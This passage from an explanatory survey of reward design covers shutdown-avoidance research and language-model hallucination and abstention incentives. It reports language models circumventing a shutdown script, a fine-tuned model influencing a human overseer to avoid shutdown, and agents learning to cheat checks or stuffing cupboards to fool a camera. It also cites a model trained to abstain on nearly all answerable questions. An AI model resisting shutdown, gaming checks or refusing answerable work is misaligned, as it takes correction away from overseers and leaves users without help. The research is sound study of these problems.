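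Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals. Staying on may help with one of them, but another, such as respecting what people want, could favor shutting down. For the robot, points for obeying the household would reduce or cancel the points it loses by stopping. Thorstad also argues that a motive to avoid shutdown in some situations doesn't show that an agent would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would defeat many of its own goals too.

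Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script and answered further problems in 88 to 95% of runs. When the models were instructed to comply with the shutdown, the rates fell to 2%, 0% and 72%. Thorstad adds that researchers at DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. The models had unfinished work, as the loss qV requires, but nobody varied how much that work was worth, so the experiment doesn't test whether more highly rewarded work strengthens resistance.

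### The off-switch test of 2017

An early experiment attached rewards to the choice between risking interruption and avoiding it. In one of the grids that Leike and colleagues built, an agent loses 1 point a step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The direct route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can instead take a longer route over a button that disables the interruption, but the researchers wanted it to ignore the button.

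The unwritten penalty for interruption is large here. If the direct route took 10 steps, an uninterrupted agent would score 40 and an interrupted one −100. A 50% chance of losing those 140 points lowers the expected score by 70, so a detour that avoids interruption would raise the expected score if it added fewer than 70 steps.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, and only A2C learned to press the button. A2C adjusts its policy towards whatever earned more reward in its own episodes. Rainbow is a development of Q-learning, which estimates each action's value on the assumption that the agent will choose the best available action afterwards. During an interruption, the program replaced Rainbow's move to the left with a move up into a wall. Rainbow learned that moving up left it in place, but its estimate for moving left stayed high, so it rated the square no lower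 than any other.

This worked only because the researchers changed Rainbow's program to record the move that took place instead of the one the agent had chosen. Both agents had the same reward, so Rainbow's indifference came from how it learned. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that this approach doesn't work with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes A2C. They also note that it ensures only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent might still learn to resist it in new situations.

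### Paying less for repeating the same length

Thornley and colleagues propose training the agent to have no preference about when it stops. The agent should always choose the episode with more reward when two are the same length, and choose at random when their lengths differ. Their method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), where a trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters in one run.

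The agent goes through the same environment many times in a series of "mini-episodes". In the i-th of these, collecting a coin worth c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)·(c/m).

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen an episode of this length in the series, and k is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in an episode of that length, stops longer episodes from giving higher rewards just because they offer more coins. Each repetition of a length multiplies its next reward by λ. The term (i − 1)/k offsets this, so that rewards don't shrink over the series if the agent uses all lengths equally.

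With two lengths, λ = 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes, an agent that always chooses the same length and collects the best coins earns a total of about 19. One that chooses between the lengths at random with equal probability earns about 67 on average. An agent that could remember its choices could earn about 102 by choosing one length 32 times and then the other 32 times. The training set-up prevents this by giving the agent no way to tell the mini-episodes apart.

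Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, for any series of two or more mini-episodes, only policies that choose all lengths equally often and collect the most coins at each length can maximise the expected return. A calculation from the published formula shows that this fails for some long series. With 64 mini-episodes, choosing one length 70% of the time earns about 67.6, slightly more than the 66.9 from choosing both lengths equally often, because the length chosen less often builds up a large bonus. With 32 mini-episodes, choosing both equally often is best. The difference is small, and the trained agents chose the lengths close to equally often anyway.

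They tested the method in small grids with coins and a button that delays the end of the episode. In their main example, the episode lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button, and the agent has time to collect a coin worth 3 only in the longer episode. Ten agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and took that coin. Ten DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took a coin worth 2 when they didn't. On a scale where 1 means an even split between lengths and 0 means always choosing the same one, the ordinary agents averaged 0.20 and the DReST agents 0.99.

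The designer may not know m, the most an agent can collect at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore removed it from the formula and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. For values from 0.1 to 10, the agents still scored above 0.5 on the same scale, so they chose the less common length at least 11% of the time. A lower λ would allow larger differences in value.

### Tests with larger models

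In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used DReST to train neural network agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them on 200 grids with new designs. Usefulness is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose, and neutrality is how evenly it chooses between lengths.

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
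|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the training grids but worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. Another possible reason is that the DReST agents chose short episodes more often, and the best coins may be easier to find in those.

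They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids. In 1,000 test questions, the model trained with an ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the larger coin. A version trained with DReST pressed the button 436 times and always took the best coin for the length it had chosen.

Another 100 questions came closer to testing real resistance by letting the model influence a human overseer, which raised its expected reward but lowered its reward at every given length. The ordinary model did this 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. A fully neutral model would never do it, and one that had merely learned to answer at random would do it about half the time, so the 47% is weak evidence of neutrality. In later tests on two larger models, DReST training lowered the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 and from 0.42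 to 0.23, which random answers alone wouldn't explain. But one of the two also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so was better at every length.

### Would a neutral agent let people stop it?

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, addresses the objection that an agent that chooses between episode lengths at random would probably resist shutdown half the time. He replies that real choices rarely fix an episode's length. The agent may stop early or late whether or not it resists, and resisting changes only the probabilities. He argues that a neutral agent would never give anything up to change them, and illustrates this with an agent that wants only paperclips.

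| Choice | Paperclips if it stops after step 1 | Paperclips if it stops after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices at each length separately. Resisting leaves it one paperclip worse off at both lengths, so it allows shutdown even though nobody has taught it a better goal than making paperclips.

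The argument holds only if resisting leaves the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none. If resisting gave the agent an extra paperclip at step 1 instead of taking one away, the neutral agent would resist too. Neutrality also doesn't prevent an agent from building non-neutral helpers if they would be useful at every length.

Some decision theorists would object that such preferences are unstable. An agent that has no preference between a short episode and either of two long ones, but prefers one long episode to the other, can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off than when it started. It might notice this and settle on a complete ranking, which could include a preference for staying on. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. He cares less about whether philosophers would call this rational than about whether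 designers can train agents to do it.

How much neutrality reduces performance is also uncertain. Thornley and colleagues call the reduction small, because their agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as ordinary ones. Cullen and colleagues found the same for agents in grids, but their language model took much longer to reach full usefulness. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that designers need better evidence of resistance to shutdown to judge whether the reduction is justified.

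These claims are partly about different losses. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with those available at the episode length it chose, so an agent that takes a 2-point coin in a short episode can get a full score. In the main example, a perfect DReST agent collects 2.5 points on average, while an ordinary one collects 3. That loss may not occur in real use, where Thornley expects a neutral agent to act as if it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown. But if the designer counted a flat battery as a shutdown, a neutral household robot wouldn't give up even a minute of cooking just to recharge.

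## What learning adds to the reward

The worked models so far mostly assume that the robot finds the best policy under its reward. An agent that learns by trial and error may never find it, and two agents with the same reward can learn different habits because they happened to try different things first.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, takes this further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he objects to reading an agent's aims off its reward at all. His argument has three premises:

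- In common training methods, the agent doesn't see the reward. The training program uses it to decide how strongly to reinforce the computations behind the agent's recent actions.
- Those computations are usually about the task. A robot that earns a reward for binning rubbish was responding to the rubbish, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up.
- Training can strengthen a habit only if the agent already shows it sometimes. The proofs that learning reaches the best policy assume that the agent tries every action in every situation again and again, which no agent does in a complex world.

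Turner concludes that a trained agent probably won't value reward for its own sake, and that reward is better seen as a tool for shaping an agent than as a description of what it will want.

One reply is that a designer can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing what it wants. If the robot often tries both cooking and tidying, and cooking earns more, training will strengthen cooking. OpenAI's racing boat circled its lagoon, as a calculation from the reward would have suggested. The objection is also weaker for an agent that plans by predicting its own reward. The best policy is therefore a reasonable forecast of behaviour in a small task that the agent can explore thoroughly. For larger tasks, a designer also needs to know what the agent tried, how often, and in what order.

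### When one task holds up another

Suppose the household asks the robot to tidy half the time and to cook the other half, and the robot earns 1 point for doing what it was asked. The best policy is to obey both kinds of request, so the tasks don't compete for time or reward. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) show in *Ray Interference* that learning can still stall in a case like this.

Let J₁ be the chance that the robot tidies when asked to tidy, and J₂ the chance that it cooks when asked to cook. The robot's program has a separate setting for each request and one shared setting, a general leaning towards tidying, which raises J₁ and lowers J₂. The training program changes all three settings in small steps, in the direction that raises J₁ + J₂ fastest. If a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂), then

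- J₁ changes at the rate 2a² − ab
- J₂ changes at the rate 2b² − ab.

The first term is what the robot learns from the task itself, and the second is the interference from the other task through the shared setting.

| Tidies when asked | Cooks when asked | Rate of change for tidying | Rate of change for cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | +0.0081 | +0.0081 |
| 10% | 30% | −0.0027 | +0.0693 |
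| 1% | 99% | +0.0001 | +0.0001 |
| 50% | 99% | +0.1225 | −0.0023 |

In the second row, the robot gets worse at tidying while it learns to cook. By the third row, it has almost nothing left to learn about cooking, and it hardly ever earns the reward that would teach it to tidy because it so rarely tidies when asked. Its overall performance stays flat for a long time, which Schaul and colleagues call a plateau. Once it starts to tidy, it learns quickly again.

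Interference between tasks produces these plateaus only when the agent also learns from its own behaviour, so that doing badly at a task means learning slowly about it. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each task its own network, and also when the agent learned from actions chosen uniformly at random or from examples labelled with the right answer. Their analysis suggests that making even 10% of actions random keeps the learning signal from vanishing.

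The delays get worse with more tasks. In simulations with eight tasks, the agents typically learned about three before the first plateau and then mostly learned the rest one at a time, with each plateau lasting exponentially longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. Performance on the last tasks declines throughout the earlier stages, so the agent starts learning them from a very low level. Each step towards learning a new task may also worsen performance on tasks the agent has already learned, and the next few steps then go to restoring it.

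A designer who stopped training when progress plateaued would have a robot that cooks when asked to tidy, and might blame the weights. At the point in training shown in the third row of the table, multiplying the reward for tidying by ten would make tidying improve 19 times as fast, and the best policy would still be to obey both requests. But if the designer had used that weight from the start, with both tasks at 10%, tidying would have delayed progress on cooking instead. A better check is to track each task separately and see whether one stalls while the other improves.

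Schaul and colleagues stress that some agents trained on many tasks do not plateau, perhaps because skill at one task helps with another, or because common improvements to training happen to reduce the interference.

### Putting every task on the same scale

The size of a reward can also determine which task an agent learns. In many training methods, each update is proportional to the difference between the return the agent got and the return it expected. A task with rewards in the thousands therefore changes a shared network far more than one with single-point rewards. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) add that the size of the updates depends on how often rewards come and how skilled the agent already is. Because the agent's skill changes during training, a designer can't set the right reward scales in advance.

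A common remedy is to clip rewards, for example by counting every positive reward as 1, but this changes the task. If the robot's 10-point banquet and 3-point meal both count as 1, the robot has a reason to finish as many dishes as possible, whatever they are worth. Clipping also leaves tasks with frequent rewards at an advantage.

PopArt instead keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns on each task, and trains the network on (return − μ)/σ. When μ or σ changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. For example, if μ = 10 and σ = 2, a normalised prediction of 1 means a return of 12. If σ then rises to 4, PopArt changes the output to 0.5, which still means 12.

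Hessel and colleagues trained single agents on 57 Atari games at once, and on 30 tasks in a 3D environment called DeepMind Lab. On their scale, 0% is the score of an agent that acts at random and 100% is a human player's.

| Training tasks | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari with clipped rewards, median game | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari with original rewards, median game | 0.3% | 107.0% |
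| DeepMind Lab, average over tasks | 60.6% | 73.5% |

With the original rewards, the agent without PopArt learned almost nothing on the typical game.

Rescaling was safe here because each episode was a single game, so no agent could leave Pong for a game with higher rewards. For a robot that can switch tasks during the day, rescaling would remove the designer's weights, just as giving every task the same maximum reward would.

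These results are from 2018, but the pull towards easy objectives that Liu and colleagues found in language models is a similar imbalance.

### Necessary steps that earn nothing

An agent can't learn from a reward it has never earned. Suppose the robot must fetch groceries before it can cook, and fetching them earns nothing. If the robot never happens to fetch groceries and then cook, raising the reward for cooking from 3 points to 300 makes no difference.

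*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies this kind of step. It defines a bottleneck as a smallest possible set of moves that includes at least one move from every route between the start and the goal. A bottleneck has "zero-incentive dynamics" if none of its moves earns more than the ordinary reward for a step.

Molinghen and Lenaerts's main test is a grid with four agents and laser beams in different colours. An agent can stand in a beam of its own colour to let the others pass, but it dies in a beam of any other colour. Each agent earns 1 point for collecting a gem or reaching the exit, and a death subtracts 1 point. The agents must cross the beams to finish, but crossing earns nothing. Two of the five training methods, MASER and HAVEN, look for useful intermediate goals. Neither did better than VDN, which doesn't look for such goals and had already failed on this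 map. When Molinghen and Lenaerts removed the zero-incentive steps, such as crossing a beam, both methods completed the task easily. They suspect that MASER and HAVEN rely on the rewards attached to intermediate goals to find those goals.

The timing of a reward also affects learning. In a second grid, the agents earned an extra reward for their first crossing of each beam, in the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The researchers delayed this reward by zero to four steps. The shorter the delay, the better the agents' policies, although the share of moves that earned a reward was the same for every delay.

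The share of moves that earn a reward is a poor guide to how hard a task is. In a small maze, Molinghen and Lenaerts disabled up to four unrewarded moves. This raised the share of rewarded moves from 3 in 101 to 3 in 97, yet an agent moving at random then reached the exit less often. For the robot, a small reward when the groceries arrive would probably help more than a larger one for the finished meal. But if the designer added it carelessly, the robot might keep fetching groceries to collect it again.

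### Habits that earn the same reward

Sometimes two habits earn equal rewards. Suppose the household checks the robot's tidying with a camera that can't show whether things are in their proper places or stuffed into cupboards. The robot earns 1 point either way, and 0 if it fails to tidy.

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published a simple model of such cases in 2026. The agent keeps a score for each action and takes it with a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. In each training step, an action's score changes in proportion to

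probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose the robot starts by putting things away properly 10% of the time, stuffing the cupboards 5% of the time and failing the other 85%. The average reward is 0.15, so both methods are 0.85 points better than average. But the robot uses the proper method twice as often, so that method's score rises by 0.085 and the other's by only 0.0425. This widens the gap, and the next step widens it further. By the same rule, when the robot succeeds 99% of the time, it puts things away properly about 95% of the time and stuffs the cupboards about 4% of the time. If the two starting probabilities had been swapped, the robot would have ended up stuffing the cupboards nearly every time.

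Real training estimates the update from a limited number of attempts, so luck matters too. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with the same probability of taking either of two equally good actions could end up favouring either one. The runs differed more when the program took bigger steps based on fewer attempts.

If one habit earns more than another, the agent's starting point influences less of the training. In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average, because the agent can solve only 80% of the problems, while cheating always earns 1. If the agent starts with honest attempts 10% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, the honest habit's score at first rises about eight times as fast as cheating's. Once the agent makes honest attempts 99% of the time and cheats the other 1%, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now earn slightly less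 than average and cheating earns 0.198 more, so further training strengthens cheating.

In this model, exact updates always lead to the action with the highest reward if training continues long enough. That supports the reply to Turner in the long run, but his point holds until then, and it holds permanently for habits that earn equal reward. Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. Agents that want to help and agents that want a high score can behave identically in training, and which motive prevails may depend on which was more common beforehand. The model has only one task and three possible actions, and Geodesic says it doesn't prove that the same thing happens in language models.

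### What agents pursue after training on two goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the order of training affects an agent's preferences. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, whichever object it was, and every other step lost 0.1. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and 96 trained on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair.

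The training described here never required the agents to choose between two goals, yet their choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

Preferences from the first stage lasted through the second, even if the two goals had nothing in common. If the goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would tend to value crosses more and learn little about black. This is probably because an agent that already heads for crosses earns the reward straight away, so shape accounts for most of the reward and colour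 adds little. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences a great deal.

The final preferences were unequal although every goal earned the same reward. So if an agent learns its tasks one after another, a designer can't infer its priorities from the reward weights alone. Brown and Young could still predict the preferences fairly accurately with a model that tracks a few numbers, such as how much the agent values each feature, and updates them as training would.

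The agents' preference for particular shapes is only weak evidence for Turner's view that training gives agents preferences about things in the world, because the mazes gave the agents no way to pursue reward except by reaching objects.

### Forgetting a rare penalty

When a penalty is rare, a learning agent may forget it, or may overreact to it and never find out that the activity was worth the risk.

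Suppose the robot learns from a record of its last 10,000 hours of work. The record contains about ten fires if the robot cooked fast throughout, but only one on average if it cooked carefully, with a 37% chance of none. As the robot gets safer, it has fewer examples of the fires it is avoiding. Once the record contains no fires, the training program never applies the penalty, so the penalty's size makes no difference.

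A robot that stored a separate estimate for every situation could keep the old one. But in a neural network, learning about one situation also changes the estimates for others, so the estimate for fast cooking may drift upwards until the robot tries it again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues first described this problem in 2016 and named it after Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll the same boulder uphill forever (*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, 2018).

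An experiment with an agent on a hill showed the problem. The agent earns more the higher it stands, but if it goes too far, it falls off and the episode ends. It only has to move up when it is low and down when it is near the edge. A standard Q-learning agent with a neural network soon learned this, but with more training it went back to always climbing and fell off.

The proposed remedy is a second network that predicts how likely a catastrophe is within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe situations and situations that came shortly before a catastrophe, and the program never discards the dangerous ones. The agent's penalty is λ times the predicted probability. On the hill, every agent with this addition eventually stopped falling. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with the addition scored higher but died about as often as those without it.

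Lipton and colleagues prove that the extra penalty reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous situations. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in danger for a share ε of the time, the agent loses at most λε in reward per step. This guarantee is more useful for a hill with a visible edge than for the kitchen. If the second network classified every hour at the stove as dangerous, ε could be 1 and the robot might stop cooking.

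*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether large penalties could make agents reliably safe in three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a person blocked every action that would have led to a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. After that, one group of agents was penalized for catastrophes but no longer blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, these agents kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty was larger than anything they could gain in an episode.

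To find out why, the researchers counted how many catastrophic actions Pong agents attempted per game while a program continued to block those actions.

| How the agent chose its actions | While still learning | With learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The number of attempts fell only when learning stopped, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. If random choices had been the main cause, always taking the most probable action should have prevented the attempts. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between about one in a billion and three in ten. Switching learning off would therefore help only if the designer did so when that probability was low.

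Blocking catastrophic actions worked better than penalties. Once a program had learned to imitate the person, it prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version had failed there because agents got more reward by dying and replaying the first level than by going on to the second, and they eventually found a way to die that the program didn't recognise.

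Training such a program also requires enough examples of catastrophes. The Pong version needed about 120, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation. A new agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, so collecting the examples took roughly four and a half hours. Saunders and colleagues calculate that it would have taken 110 days if the agent had already learned to attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations.

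These rates come from small networks and older training methods, so we can't use them to estimate how often current systems forget. Any agent that learns mainly from its recent behaviour still faces the same difficulty.

### Early over-caution

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes the opposite error in a grid where an agent must cross an island without stepping into the water. Falling in brings a penalty and ends the episode. Early falls led a standard agent to give low values to almost every square, including safe ones. It then avoided the water by moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start, and it rarely reached the goal. When the researchers also told the agent how far it was from the nearest water, it learned to cross.

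The same paper's motionless agent controlled a simulated hand that had to turn a pen without dropping it. It used a method for constrained problems, with a limit of one drop per 100 episodes on average. The researchers blame the early penalties, but keeping still may also have been the right answer if even a skilled hand would drop the pen more often than that. The island example is clearer evidence of a learning error, because a safe route to the goal existed.

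Giving agents an estimate of how soon they were likely to fail made them safer and more successful. With the hand, drops during training fell from about 6,700 to 4,800, while average return rose from about 4,200 to 7,200. These figures are averages over five training runs with a looser limit of 0.1.

A designer could also try to make an over-cautious agent less cautious by resetting it, so that early accidents lose their influence. When the researchers did this on the island, the agent had many more accidents and didn't perform much better. Resets make an agent forget, while permanent records of danger, like those of Lipton and colleagues, could preserve mistaken caution, so a designer has to know which error an agent is making before choosing a remedy.

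### The hot stove effect

Even a learner with a perfect memory can become too cautious. Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, explained why in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

Suppose an option gives 2 points with probability 0.9 and takes away 10 with probability 0.1, so it is worth 0.8 points on average. The alternative always gives 0. A learner keeps choosing the risky option until its average observed result is below zero, then switches permanently to the safe one.

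If the first loss comes on try k, the learner's total is 2(k − 1) − 10, which is negative for any k up to 5. The learner therefore quits if it loses any of its first five tries, and the chance of this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A learner that gets through the first five tries without a loss can still quit after a later run of bad luck. In the long run, 56% of learners give up an option they should have kept.

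The opposite mistake, overrating a bad option, corrects itself. If the chance of a loss were 0.2, the option would be worth −0.4 on average. A lucky learner might overrate it at first, but would keep choosing it and eventually learn that it was bad. An unlucky learner with a good option stops choosing it, so it never gets the results that would correct its estimate.

Only the average penalty mattered when the robot knew the true chance of a fire, but when it has to learn that chance, how rare fires are matters too. If the option loses 1,198 points with probability 0.001, which keeps its average at 0.8, only 0.5% of learners now quit within five tries, but about 60% eventually do.

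If the penalty for a kitchen fire is 500 points, fast cooking is worth 2.5 points an hour on average. A robot that already knows tidying is worth 0.9 points an hour, and gives up cooking if its average reward from cooking falls below that, will quit after any fire in its first 238 hours of cooking, or about 30 days. The chance of such a fire is 21%. If the penalty were 5,000 points, fast cooking would be worth −2 points an hour, but a robot that had never started a fire would value it at 3. Half of all robots would cook for about 87 days or longer before their first fire. A rare penalty can therefore lead most learners to take too much risk at first and make some of them too cautious later.

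A designer can reduce the hot stove effect by making the learner try an option several times before judging it. With the 10-point loss, the average is below zero in 13% of cases after 20 tries and in 2% after 100. This is reasonable if the losses are harmless, but each extra hour of fast cooking could burn down the kitchen. Robots in different households could instead share their records. A thousand robots that each cooked for eight hours a day would start about eight fires a day, so they could estimate the risk to within about 20% after two weeks and about 112 fires.

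## Penalties and avoidance in language models

Suppose the household robot also uses a language model to answer questions, and somebody asks whether the milk is still good. The robot can answer, say that it doesn't know, refuse, or open the fridge and read the label. Each option has its own reward and risk, as cooking, tidying and idling did. Saying "I don't know" corresponds to idling, because it can't be wrong but doesn't help anyone.

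### The answering threshold

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose λ points and "I don't know" earn nothing. If the robot's answer is correct with probability q, answering has an expected score of

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

This is positive when q > λ/(1 + λ). A designer who wants the robot to answer only when its confidence exceeds t should therefore set λ = t/(1 − t).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Value of answering at 60% confidence | Value at 80% confidence |
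|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalising errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and "I don't know" earns *a* points. The model should then answer when its probability of being correct, *q*, is greater than (1 + *a*)/2, so raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses this scoring for medical and mathematical questions and treats *a* as tunable.

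The threshold works only if the robot's confidence is accurate. With a penalty of 3, a robot that is 80% confident will answer, but if it is right on only 60% of such questions, it loses an average of 0.6 points on each.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

If a test does not penalize errors, an answer with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models work this way, and that this helps explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A model that abstains on the other 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores 64 on average but gives 36 false answers. With a penalty of 3 points per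 error, the guessing model would average −44.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing some falsehoods.

Grading is only half of their explanation, because models make such errors before anyone rewards them for answers. A language model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly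 match the text it learned from. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text poorly.

Kalai and colleagues support their claims about grading with an argument and a survey of benchmarks, but they trained no models. The argument shows what would maximise a test score, though developers don't necessarily train models on the scores they report. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

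*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations for hallucinations and calls them complementary to this one. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. The other is that people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward false answers that raters agree with. Kalai and colleagues dispute that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would lack most of a language model's abilities.

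Kalai and his co-authors propose writing the penalty into the instructions for each question, so that a model can adjust to it. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they call these "open rubric" evaluations. They acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. It also leaves out other ways to express doubt, such as hedging or asking a question.

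### Training with a separate reward for abstaining

Testing whether the grading causes the guessing requires changing the reward and keeping everything else the same. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL* with two language models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Under one reward, a correct answer earned 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", lost 1. Under the other, "I don't know" earned 0. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives average results when the models also received retrieved documents.

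| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama, abstaining loses 1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, abstaining earns 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, before training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen, abstaining loses 1 | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, abstaining earns 0 | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

When abstaining scored the same as an error, both models almost stopped abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The separate reward brought abstention back. For Llama, it reduced wrong answers by 28.9 points and correct answers by 7.8 points, which is a good trade unless a correct answer is worth almost four times as much as avoiding a wrong one.

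Neither model ended up always abstaining, though Qwen came close on the hardest questions. On the MuSiQue question set, without retrieved documents, it abstained 91% of the time, answered correctly 3.6% of the time and incorrectly 5.3%. With a 1-point penalty for each error, it would have scored slightly higher by never answering.

Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward for Llama on CRAG.

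| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold in theory | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The abstention rate rose with the reward for abstaining. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed many wrong answers and few correct ones, but raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed more correct answers than wrong ones.

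*TIAR* (2026) objects that a neutral reward for abstaining fixes the threshold for answering at 50%, however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed: 1 point if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. An attempt is worth −1, 0 and 1 point in those three cases, so the model should still switch from abstaining to answering at 50%. However, the new reward makes the difference between the two options larger, which may speed up learning.

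A model can also abstain far too much without any penalty. Wei and colleagues compared their method with one that teaches by example. They collected questions that a model had failed in all of 256 attempts, and trained it to answer those with "I don't know". On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this training cut the share of correct answers from 83.0% to 2.4%, and the model abstained on 91.3%. The model trained with a neutral reward for abstaining got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%. The first model abstained too much because of how it generalised from its examples, but an observer who saw only its answers could easily have blamed a penalty.

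### Why models can ignore the size of a penalty

A larger penalty for errors should make a model abstain more often, but in an earlier attempt to train one model for many penalties, the model's error rate hardly changed with the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to GRPO, a common training method for language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each response's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation.

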